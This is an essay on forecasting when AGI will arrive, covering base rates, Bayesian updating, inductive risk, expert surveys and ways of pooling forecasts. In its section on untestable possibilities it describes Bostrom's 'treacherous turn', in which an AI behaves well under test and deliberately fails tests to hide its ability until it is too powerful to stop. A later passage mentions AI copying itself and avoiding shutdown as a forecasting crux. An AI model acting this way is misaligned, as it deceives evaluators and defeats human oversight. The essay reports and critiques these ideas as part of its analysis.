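To choose f, a forecaster needs a *reference class*, the set of past cases from which she takes her base rate. Davidson uses four and considers the argument from each fairly weak.

Davidson thinks the most relevant class is ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field has set out to build. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. An optimist could use them to argue for an f of about 50, but the list leaves out projects that failed. Davidson's more cautious estimate from this class is 300. He also checks that his method wouldn't predict too many successes in other fields. Scientists are trying to build many transformative technologies, and if each had a high chance of success every year, we should expect a large number to succeed each decade. He concludes that f should be above 100.

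Major economic transitions seem to support a much lower chance. There have been two in about 10,000 years, farming and industry, which is one every 5,000 years, or a chance of 0.2% per decade. But most technological progress has happened recently. If the chance of a transition depends on how much progress people make rather than on how much time passes, Davidson calculates that it could now be as high as 1 in 130 a year. The base rate can therefore vary greatly with what the forecaster assumes about the cause of these transitions.

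The best data come from well-known mathematical conjectures, which mathematicians have settled at a rate of about 1 in 170 a year. Davidson gives this class the least weight because proving a conjecture isn't much like building AGI. Across all his classes, f ranges from 50 to 3,000, which puts the chance of AGI in the next ten years at 7.8% to 0.3%.

A sceptic might prefer to use past promises about AI. If ten people had each promised AGI by a certain date and all ten dates had passed, Laplace's rule would give the next such promise a 1 in 12 chance. That is the chance of a promise being kept on time, which can be low even for a technology that eventually arrives, because promises fail whenever a technology takes longer than people hope. A computer did become chess champion, for example, but thirty years late. The failed promises are also largely the same evidence as the seventy years without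 AGI, so a forecaster who has already put T = 70 into the formula shouldn't lower her credence again because Herbert Simon's prediction for 1985 failed.

### Counting effort instead of years

Twenty people looking for a lost ring will search more of a field in an hour than one person will. Likewise, a year in which thousands of researchers work on AI probably offers more chances of success than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the total research ever done on AI, measured in years of researchers' work. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, while the American research workforce as a whole had grown by about 4%. This roughly doubles his central estimate for AGI by 2036, from 4% to 8%. (These estimates are higher than the 2.6% above because they run from 2020.)

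If a trial is instead a 1% increase in the largest amount of computing power used to develop an AI system, his estimate rises to 15%. His more cautious calculation assumed that the most expensive training run would cost $100 million by 2036, a figure developers passed within a few years.

Rapid growth in computing power does not by itself justify a much higher estimate, because each increase that fails to produce AGI counts as another failed trial. Davidson combined all his methods, assigned an initial 10% chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%. He calculated that the 8% should fall to 4.6% if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. It had not arrived under his definition, so 4.6% is now a better summary of his method than the usually quoted 8%.

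### From the starting point to a present credence

These figures are all designed to exclude evidence about what AI systems can do, so the woman in isolation has never heard of ChatGPT, for example. To reach a credence she could act on, she has to learn about the past seventy years of results and update on them using Bayes' rule.

Suppose she starts with a 2.6% probability that AGI is less than ten years away, which is odds of 10 to 369. If the results are 3 times as likely when that is true as when it is false, her odds become 30 to 369, or about 7.5%. If they are 20 times as likely, her odds become 200 to 369, or about 35%. These ratios are only illustrations, and most of the dispute about dates is over how large the actual ratio is.

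Suppose that, among the possible histories of AI in which AGI arrives by 2036, 80% have systems in 2026 that are about as good and as uneven as ours. The ratio is 3 if 27% of the histories in which AGI arrives later or never also have such systems, and 20 if only 4% do. A sceptic who thinks fluent but forgetful language models could easily appear fifty years before AGI should choose a ratio around 3. A believer who finds it hard to imagine such systems existing for decades without leading to AGI should choose one around 20. Neither can measure the ratio, because we have seen only one history.

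The starting point also matters. The woman in the earlier example went from 30% to 39% after the gains and failures of 2026, but someone who started at Davidson's 2.6% would reach only 3.9% on the same evidence. Davidson's figure leaves out everything that AI systems achieved before 2026 too, so the ratio used to update it has to cover those achievements as well as the news of 2026.

Counting effort makes it easier to use the same evidence twice. Test scores are rising partly because computing power is growing fast, so a forecaster who has raised her starting credence because of that growth has already counted some of the reason for the higher scores. She can then learn only from how far the scores are above or below what she would expect from that much computing power. She would also be counting evidence twice if she chose a low f because modern AI impressed her and then updated on how impressive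 it is.

A sceptic can reach a much lower figure by arguing that AGI still needs several separate breakthroughs. With Laplace's optimistic f of 2, Davidson gives any one breakthrough that researchers had sought since 1956 a 20% chance of arriving between 2020 and 2036. If three independent breakthroughs are missing, the chance that all three arrive in that period is 0.2³, or 0.8%. This figure is so low mainly because it assumes independence. If one better training method could provide lasting memory, reliability and sound judgement together, the chance would be close to 20% again. Language models' abilities have tended to rise together, which counts against full independence, but their long-term memory has lagged so far behind that it may well be a separate problem.

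### Extraordinary claims and missing barriers

Many sceptics about AGI cite the maxim, popularised by Carl Sagan, that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. This is good advice if "extraordinary" means "improbable", because the lower a person's prior, the larger the likelihood ratio she needs. To get from a prior of 2.6% to 50%, the evidence would have to be about 37 times as likely if AGI is near as if it isn't. From a prior of one in a million, the ratio would have to be about a million.

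However, ordinary-looking evidence can be enough to support a very improbable claim. Suppose a newspaper reports that ticket 4,817,203 has won a lottery with ten million tickets. The prior probability that this ticket would win was one in ten million, but a reader should still believe the report. A newspaper that made a mistake would be very unlikely to print exactly that number, so the report has an enormous likelihood ratio.

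The maxim also applies to confident doubt. In late 2025, the online sceptic put the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below 1 in 1,000. If he had used the formula with f at 300, he would have started at about 1.9%. To get from there to 1 in 1,000, he would need evidence about 19 times as likely if AGI does not arrive by then as if it does. The slow learning of current systems supports his view, but it would have to be remarkably strong evidence, and the systems' successes would have to count for very little.

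People often use "extraordinary" to mean strange instead of improbable. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski argued in a talk that belief in superintelligence resembles many past beliefs, all mistaken, that the world was about to be transformed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for decades, published a reply. *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* accepts that strangeness is a reason for suspicion at first, but argues that it should carry little weight once someone has heard the arguments. Many people have wrongly believed they could fly, but anyone who bet against the Wright brothers for that reason, without looking at the engineering, lost. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, calls rejecting a claim because it sounds absurd the "absurdity heuristic", and points out that the present would have sounded absurd to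 people in the past.

This is right for a listener who can judge the arguments well, but most people can't check every step of a long argument about AI. If a listener would miss the flaw in half of all bad arguments, failing to find one should only double the odds she gives to the argument being good. So she can reasonably remain suspicious of a strange conclusion even when she can't find a flaw in the argument for it. MIRI also concedes that we should start out thinking it unlikely that we live at a turning point in history. But turning points have happened before, and the people who lived through them should have been able to recognise the evidence.

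The claim that nobody can build a machine with general intelligence needs evidence, even though a single such machine would disprove it. Some sceptics try to avoid giving any by placing the *burden of proof* on believers. They may borrow the philosopher Karl Popper's point that one black swan would disprove the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans can prove it. They then treat their own claim as true until the machine appears. But Popper's point concerns which observations could settle a question, not what to believe in the meantime. Nobody should assume that a newly discovered mushroom is harmless to everyone just because no death has yet disproved it.

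The failure to build AGI so far is also weak evidence that it is impossible. Suppose that in 1956 someone thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and used an f of 300 for the case where it was possible. After seventy years without success, that 20% should have risen to only 24%. Her credence in AGI by 2036 should be 2.0%, compared with 2.6% if she had given no chance to its being impossible. Someone who is confident that AGI is impossible needs an argument that would rule it out, such as those from complex systems or Gödel's theorem, and has to defend it against the objections.

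Believers, in turn, ask doubters to name the barrier that will stop AI. This is a fair question for someone who says AGI is impossible, but not for someone who only thinks it is far off. No known law of physics forbids fusion power stations, but nobody has built one. A project can take a century because of many ordinary difficulties, even if no single one would stop it. The lack of a known barrier is therefore good evidence that AGI is possible, but weak evidence about when it will arrive.

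The burden of proof in a criminal court sets how sure a jury must be before it convicts. A jury that thinks a defendant is 70% likely to be guilty should still acquit him, because convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one. If it is ten times as bad, the jury should convict only when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure. This threshold doesn't affect how likely the jury should think it is that the defendant is guilty. People who argue about the burden of proof for AGI often confuse how likely AGI is with how sure we should be before acting on it.

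### How sure is sure enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid this kind of judgement. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide how much evidence is enough. That should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We demand far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

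Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decisions to others. Davidson does roughly this when he reports 8%. Rudner had anticipated the reply and argued that a scientist who reports a probability has still accepted that the probability is about right. Jeffrey's view remains a good ideal for forecasters, since a reader can combine an honest estimate of 8% with her own view of the stakes. If the forecaster has already raised the figure as a precaution, the reader may count the danger twice.

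Heather Douglas, who revived Rudner's argument in 2000, showed that inductive risk also affects how scientists produce their data. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers, from a study of the chemical dioxin, disagreed about how many showed cancer. Someone more afraid of missing a poison than of raising a false alarm might count the doubtful slides as cancer. People who test AI face similar choices, such as whether to count a task as a success when the model finished it but broke an instruction. Douglas allows values to influence how much evidence is enough, but not to replace evidence, so the danger of AGI is a reason to take a 5% chance of it seriously but not to raise the estimate to 20%.

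Supporters of *pragmatic encroachment* go further and claim that stakes can affect whether a person knows something. In an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose, a man remembers that his bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If he has no urgent reason to pay in a cheque, he seems to know that the bank will be open this Saturday. If he will lose his house unless he pays it in by Monday, he no longer seems to know this, even though his memory is the same. Supporters conclude that knowledge requires more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. Critics reply that he knows just as much in both cases, but has more reason to double-check when his house is at stake.

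If the supporters are right, a person who gives AGI a 3% chance of arriving by 2036 might truly say in casual conversation that she knows it won't, but not when she is deciding whether to cancel a government's only research programme on AI safety. Similarly, a believer might not be able to truly say she knows AGI will arrive by 2030 when she is about to spend her pension because she expects it. The stakes don't change the chance that AGI will arrive, so we can settle most of the practical questions without deciding who is right about the word "know".

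### Possibilities that no test could rule out

High stakes can also tempt people to protect a frightening possibility from evidence. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar and philosopher John Danaher sees this in Nick Bostrom's argument that superintelligence could destroy humanity. Danaher isn't arguing that AGI is impossible or far off, and he says reasonable worries about AI can survive his criticism.

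His comparison starts with the problem of evil. If a deer dies slowly in a forest fire and nobody ever knows, its suffering seems to serve no purpose, and many philosophers take such suffering as evidence against a good and all-powerful God. *Sceptical theists* reply that human minds are too limited to judge whether such suffering is pointless, since God may have a reason for it that we couldn't understand.

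Bostrom discusses the suggestion that developers could test an AI system in a sealed environment and release it only if it behaved well. He answers that a clever enough system with bad aims would behave well until it was too powerful to stop, which he calls the *treacherous turn*. It might even fail tests on purpose to hide its ability. Danaher points out that Bostrom, like the sceptical theists, denies that we can infer what a superior mind is really like from how it seems.

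Critics of sceptical theism say it would leave believers unable to act. Someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree should obviously help, but a sceptical theist can't rule out that the suffering serves some greater good. Danaher thinks the treacherous turn raises a similar problem. If an AI could hide its intelligence, then for all we know IBM's quiz-playing program Watson was already doing so. One response is to reject the argument as absurd, since we rightly rely on testing everywhere else in engineering. Another is to accept the argument and conclude that we should stop all AI research at once, which is more than Bostrom recommends. Danaher doesn't settle on either response, but he suggests that the debate gives too much weight to merely possible scenarios.

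A reasonable position between these two conclusions is to trust a system's good behaviour in tests less as testers find more evidence that it can understand a test and plan around it. Good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims only if a system with bad aims would probably behave just as well, which requires both abilities. Watson had neither, so there was no reason to suspect it, but testers can look for them in newer systems.

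The same fault can appear in arguments about whether AGI is near. A believer who explains every failed test by saying the model was hiding its ability has made her view immune to evidence, and so has a sceptic who explains every success by saying the model must have seen the answer. Both explanations are sometimes true, but each needs its own evidence, such as an experiment in which the model does better when it has no reason to hide its ability, or worse when it can't look anything up.

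### What to believe and what to prepare for

People sometimes treat uncertainty about AI as a reason not to worry about it. In 2023 Scott Alexander named this the "safe uncertainty fallacy", the argument that because nobody has any idea what will happen, everything will be fine. He observed that if astronomers saw an enormous alien spaceship approaching the Earth, nobody could predict what it would do, but that would hardly be reassuring. Someone who has no idea whether AGI will arrive by 2036 can't be confident either that it will or that it won't. The opposite mistake, treating a disaster as likely because nobody can rule it out, is equally bad.

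Whether to prepare depends on more than the credence. Suppose preparing costs C, and that if AGI arrives and nobody has prepared, the loss is L. Preparation would prevent a share s of that loss. With p for the probability of AGI, preparing is worthwhile on average if

p × s × L > C

Suppose C is £1 billion, L is £1,000 billion and s is 5%. Preparing is worthwhile if p is above 2%, so a sceptic who puts p at 2.6% and a believer who puts it at 35% should both support it, without having to settle their disagreement first. If s is only 0.5%, p has to be above 20%, so the believer should support preparing and the sceptic should oppose it.

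Some sceptics are in effect arguing that s is small. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote the computer scientist Michael Littman, who compared proposing safety mechanisms for AGI now to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. They reply that the comparison fails because AI systems already exist and researchers can study them. This is a good answer if AGI will resemble present systems. People who think AGI needs an entirely different method have more reason to agree with Littman, but they could still support preparations that don't depend on the method, such as training more inspectors.

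People can also abuse the formula. If L is large enough, even a one in a billion chance seems to justify almost any expense, so someone could use the formula to demand money for protection against demons. A base rate gives some defence against this. Davidson's low estimate of 1% is based on the history of technology, unlike a probability that someone invents because she can't prove it is zero.

Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts of AGI as governments treat a possible war over Taiwan. Defence planners work out how they would respond to such a war without first agreeing on how likely it is. Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, because an official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance doesn't know whether anything she does would change it. Officials and investors have different aims and limits, so they may reasonably make different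 plans even if they accept the same forecast.

They advise that governments can wait for signs of lost jobs before changing their programmes for workers, but should base security measures on what AI systems can do. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing in advance the events that would force a change of plan, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research. Models can now finish longer tasks, and Claude does a growing share of Anthropic's research, which suggests that someone who expects AGI to take decades should decide soon what would change her mind.

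## How much weight expert opinion and forecasts deserve

A forecaster using base rates and test results can defend a wide range of probabilities for AGI arriving early, because nobody can measure how strongly this evidence supports an early date. The opinions of other informed people may help her narrow that range. Thousands of researchers and forecasters have given dates for AGI, ranging from 2028 to almost the end of the century.

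### The main forecasts

AI Impacts, a research group that studies where AI is heading, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports the latest results, published in September 2026 but based on answers from December 2024. The 1,580 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. The Forecasting Research Institute questioned its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, where by 26 July 2026 about 1,800 people had answered one question on general AI and about 1,900 another.

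| Forecast | Date of answers | What has to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | A system on sale outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | about 2057 |
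| Metaculus, "weakly general AI" | July 2026 | One system passes a short list of tests, including an exam and an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | July 2026 | One system passes a harder list, which includes assembling a model car | October 2032 |

The panel's date takes some arithmetic, because its median year of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. The chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore

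0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

or 40%, so anyone who quotes 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI more likely than not has misread the forecast. The same experts gave conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065, which become 20% and 60%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.50/0.80, or 62.5%, which is around 2057. These figures are approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person.

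The panel also forecast whether most panellists will *agree* that AGI exists, which they might do only some years after it arrives. Forecasts of other people's opinions are easy to misreport, because the share of people expected to choose an answer can be mistaken for the probability that it will be the most popular answer. A caterer who expects 30% of wedding guests to choose the fish, for example, may be certain that it won't be the most popular dish. According to updates in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute revised an earlier report after readers pointed out that it had made this kind of mistake.

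The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, forecasts a milestone nearer than AGI that it calls the Automated Coder. This is an AI that the leading AI company would find so useful that it would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A company could have such an AI well before any machine matched people across nearly all intellectual tasks, so the project's dates for the Automated Coder aren't dates for AGI.

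Differences in definition explain only some of the spread in the table. The AI Impacts question about tasks looks harder to satisfy than the panel's definition, because it includes physical work and requires machines to be cheaper than people, yet its forecast date is about fifteen years earlier.

### How wording changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact wording of the AI Impacts questions. One asks when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the other asks when machines will be able to do the same for every occupation. Both tell respondents to consider what is feasible, not what employers will adopt.

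An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could also do every occupation. Full automation of occupations should therefore come no later than a machine that can do every task. In every survey round, however, researchers have put full automation decades later, and in the latest round the gap was 56 years. Each question went to a random subset of respondents, so individual researchers may not have contradicted themselves, but at least one of the two dates is badly wrong as a summary of what researchers expect.

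Grace and colleagues don't know the cause, but they suggest several possibilities. Before the question about all occupations, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then name a job likely to be among the last automated. Thinking about specific jobs first may have led them to give later dates. Some respondents may also have ignored the instruction about feasibility. And only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

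Respondents most often named "Computer and Mathematical" jobs as likely to be automated last, with 91 answers. These jobs are close to their own work, and AI has since advanced fastest in this area. The respondents may have been making the mistake that Susskind calls "Not Us Thinking".

The wording of a question can change the forecast date even when the event stays the same. AI Impacts asks half its respondents how likely a milestone is within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. It asks the other half how many years it will take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In 2023, the first group's answers implied an even chance of machines doing every task by 2057, and the second group's implied an even chance by 2040. The published date of 2047 gives equal weight to both.

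A forecaster should therefore not put much weight on whether the survey's estimate is 2042 or 2050. The change between rounds is more informative, because AI Impacts asks almost identical questions each time, so any distortion from the wording probably stays about the same.

### Which way the forecasts have moved

According to Portfolio, the forecast date in the AI Impacts surveys for machines doing every task was 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, which counts against the old joke that human-level AI is always the same number of years away.

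*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. That is close to the most recent estimate from AI Impacts, but the earlier survey used a less demanding definition, a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. So researchers may have become more optimistic since 2013 mainly about how capable machines will be in the 2040s.

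The big shift in forecasts between 2022 and 2023 also looks odd beside the forecasts for specific tasks. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 such tasks in both years. The expected dates moved earlier for 21 and later for 11, and the average shift was one year earlier. But the expected date for AI being able to do every task moved thirteen years earlier. Respondents evidently didn't derive that date from their forecasts for specific tasks, and the launch of ChatGPT may have changed their general impression of AI more than their view of any particular ability.

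Sarma and colleagues report that Metaculus forecasts of the time until AGI have fallen from about fifty years to about five. But an average can also move because different people take part. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* avoids this problem by following named forecasters. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, all of AI Futures, moved their dates later during 2025, and Kokotajlo and Lifland moved theirs earlier in 2026. The August update by Lifland and colleagues made their forecasts slightly earlier still. FutureSearch, which publishes a version of the same exercise, admits that its common definition of AGI fits the forecasts of some of the people it follows only loosely.

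The Forecasting Research Institute has also questioned many of the same people twice, asking how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Over nine months, expectations rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for the average expert and from 7.50 to 7.89 for the average superforecaster. About three-quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

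### What researchers think of present methods

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), in which 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The question covered all current approaches, although The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* presents the result as a verdict on language models. The question was also limited to scaling up, so a researcher who expects AGI to come from today's models plus a new kind of memory could answer "very unlikely".

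According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 67% of the survey's 475 participants were academics and 19% worked for companies. Participants chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the AGI questions, the 76% would be about 110 people, who were probably more interested in the subject than the other participants. The survey accompanied a study that ran from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so it predates much of the progress from reinforcement learning.

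In a newer poll, not all the researchers who said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough thought it was far off. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the news site Cybernews questioned 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it was trained for. Of the respondents, 52.4% said that AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough. On timing, 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. Since 52.4% and 66% add up to 118.4%, at least 18% of respondents must have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it already exists or will within five years.

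The poll had 103 respondents, so chance alone could shift a figure near 50% by about ten percentage points either way, and the respondents may not be typical. Still, some of the researchers who doubt present methods don't expect a long wait. Only 3.9% said that nobody can build AGI, though this doesn't show that the arguments for that claim are wrong.

### Who counts as an expert

People who build AI systems know them well but may have no skill at forecasting, as Grace and colleagues point out about their own respondents. Superforecasters have that skill but usually know less about AI. Neither group consistently expects faster progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a pilot study that asked whether AI might soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. Forecasters who specialise in AI gave this a median chance of 20%, and superforecasters gave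 it 8%. But when the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time, the superforecasters' median was 2028 and the experts' was 2030.

Researchers' views also vary with where they work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. Company staff can see newer systems, but their jobs also attract people who already expect AGI soon.

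The mix of people in a survey can therefore change its result. Suppose that 20% of academics and 60% of company researchers expect AGI by 2035. The overall figure will be 28% if four-fifths of the sample are academics, and 40% if half are. Portfolio notes that AI Impacts probably surveys too few people from the leading companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues where it finds its respondents. Including more of them might well give an earlier date.

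AI Impacts got replies from 15% of the researchers it invited to its 2023 survey and 10% of those it invited to the latest one. A reader commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) argued that researchers who aren't worried about AI may have ignored the invitation. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", that respondents were paid, and that a response rate of about 10% is normal for lists this long. The one relevant bias AI Impacts found was that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to reply, and they expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than others did. Correcting for this would move the forecast date earlier, while sceptics of the survey usually suspect it should be later. AI Impacts still treats the forecasts as rough estimates.

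A large sample can also look more informative than it is. Researchers read the same papers, use the same models and hear the same rumours, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of *n* people have an average correlation of *ρ*, their average opinion is only as accurate as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 1,580 respondents and a correlation of just 0.1, that is about ten people. Sarma and colleagues take encouragement from the fact that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates. But people who forecast on Metaculus can read the surveys and the models, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if each method had reached its result alone.

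Someone who adopts a single good expert's forecast will usually be too confident, even if the expert has judged her own uncertainty well. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that experts' uncertainty about their own forecasts and their disagreement with one another each account for about half of the total variation. Measured as variance, the whole panel's uncertainty is therefore about twice that of a typical member. If one expert's standard deviation is 10 years, the panel's is about 14.

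### Forecasters who debated and hardly moved

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Forecasting Research Institute study that tested whether people who disagree converge once they have heard each other's reasons. The study was an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The 22 participants included sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and AI experts who were worried about catastrophe. They read background material, discussed the arguments at length and looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

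The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

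The two groups agreed on more than these figures suggest. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that AI would cause human extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at most economically important work by 2100. Their dispute was about catastrophe, so it doesn't show that sceptics and believers would be just as stubborn about when AGI will arrive.

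Ignorance of the other side's arguments is unlikely to explain why the two groups disagree. They may have started from very different priors. If so, they would need much stronger evidence than is likely to appear by 2030 to reach agreement. Conditional forecasts can show which evidence would matter most. In the study that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, estimates of a great acceleration rose to 18% in scenarios where AI outperformed human researchers on month-long projects.

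### When an equal disagrees

Philosophers call two people *epistemic peers* if they have the same evidence and are about equally good at judging it. In a 2007 paper, David Christensen imagines two friends who each work out everyone's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other gets $45. If they have been equally reliable in the past, the first friend should think $45 about as likely as $43. She can't dismiss her friend's answer as wrong, because that assumes her own is right.

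Adam Elga defended a general version of this view in the same year. He argued that a person in a disagreement should judge how likely she is to be right from the circumstances of the disagreement alone, setting aside who said what. For peers that probability is 50%, so they should give each other's opinions equal weight.

Thomas Kelly objects that the equal-weight view ignores how well each person reasoned. Suppose the evidence supports a 20% chance of AGI by some date. One forecaster judges it well and says 20%, while her peer misjudges it and says 80%. Under the equal-weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly thinks the forecaster who reasoned well may stay closer to 20%, because that is what the evidence supports.

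Kelly has a good point about what the evidence supports, but the forecasters can't easily use it because each of them thinks she is the one who reasoned well. The friends in the restaurant can check their answers with a calculator, but nobody can check a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes. Until then, a forecaster who discovers that capable people disagree with her has learned that capable people often misjudge this evidence, and she might be one of them.

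Equal weight applies only to peers, and Elga thinks that people seldom count each other as peers when their dispute involves many connected questions. A sceptic about AGI may believe that her opponents are also wrong about benchmarks, the brain and the economics of research, and so see little reason to trust their dates for AGI. But they could discount her views for the same reason. If she wants to give them less weight, she needs reasons that don't depend on the dispute, such as a worse forecasting record or less knowledge of current systems.

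### Two ways to combine credences

Someone who decides to give two opinions equal weight still has to choose how to average them. Suppose one forecaster gives AGI by a certain date a 0.1% chance and another gives it 50%. The ordinary average is

(0.1% + 50%) / 2 ≈ 25%

The alternative is to take the geometric mean of the odds, which for two people is the square root of their product. The odds are 1 to 999 and 1 to 1, so the pooled odds are

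√(1/999 × 1) ≈ 0.032

which is a probability of about 3%. The same two opinions therefore support either a one-in-four chance or a one-in-thirty chance.

The ordinary average is correct for someone who thinks one of the forecasters has the right picture of the world but can't tell which. If she thinks each is equally likely to be right, she should estimate the chance of AGI as half of 0.1% plus half of 50%, or about 25%. The geometric mean suits cases where both forecasters have roughly the right picture but misjudge the strength of the evidence in opposite directions.

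The geometric mean also gives the same result whether the forecasters pool their credences before or after updating on new evidence. Suppose both see evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by that date as if it won't. The geometric mean gives 24% in either order, while the ordinary average gives 77% if they pool first and 46% if they update first.

The weakness of the geometric mean is that one overconfident person can dominate it. If the sceptic lowered his figure from 0.1% to one in a billion, the ordinary average would stay at about 25%, but the geometric mean would fall from 3% to 0.003%. He could pull it down as far as he liked by exaggerating his certainty, and a credence of zero would take it to zero.

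AI Impacts fits a curve to each researcher's answers, giving a probability for every year, and then takes the ordinary average of the curves. In its 2023 survey, the average probability that machines would be able to do every task by 2027 was 10%. This needn't be the view of a typical researcher, because the average would also be 10% if one researcher in eight were 80% sure and everyone else gave it no chance. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting and combining the curves require judgement.

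Both kinds of average can be too cautious when people have separate evidence. Suppose two doctors each start at 50% and each reach 70% after a different test. If the tests are independent, multiplying the doctors' odds gives 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 84%. Averaging their probabilities gives only 70%. AI forecasters share so much of their evidence that averaging their forecasts is usually more accurate than multiplying their odds.

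### How extreme a credence can be

A forecaster who has studied AGI carefully may reasonably trust her own judgement more than a panel's. Suppose the panel gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and she takes a weighted arithmetic average of its estimate and her own, with one-quarter of the weight on the panel's. Her final estimate should then be at least 10%, even if her own was 0%, and at most 85%, even if her own was 100%. If she gave the panel only one-tenth of the weight, the limits would be 4% and 94%.

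The geometric mean can give lower figures. If her own credence was 0.1% and she gave the panel a quarter of the weight, she would end at about 0.5%. But people with extreme credences usually get them from a general picture of how intelligence or technology works. The main danger is that the whole picture is wrong, and the ordinary average suits that situation.

The limits depend on the date and the definition. The panel's figures imply a 20% chance of strictly defined AGI by 2039, and presumably a good deal less by 2032. If its figure for 2032 were 8%, giving it a quarter of the weight would allow a credence as low as 2%, so a sceptic at 2% or 3% would be within the limits. A 3% credence would be extreme for the Metaculus question on the "first general AI system", because forecasters there gave an even chance by October 2032.

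Even with the strict definition, the disagreement rules out the online sceptic's credence of less than 1 in 1,000 for AGI by the end of 2032, unless he can show that the others are very unreliable. If some informed people put the chance at 20%, he can stay below 1 in 1,000 only by giving them less than a 1 in 200 chance of being right. A believer who is 99% sure of AGI by 2030 has a similar problem. If she allows a 10% chance that people who say 20% have judged the evidence correctly, her credence should fall to

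0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 0.91

She can still be confident at 91%, but the chance she gives to being wrong has risen ninefold.
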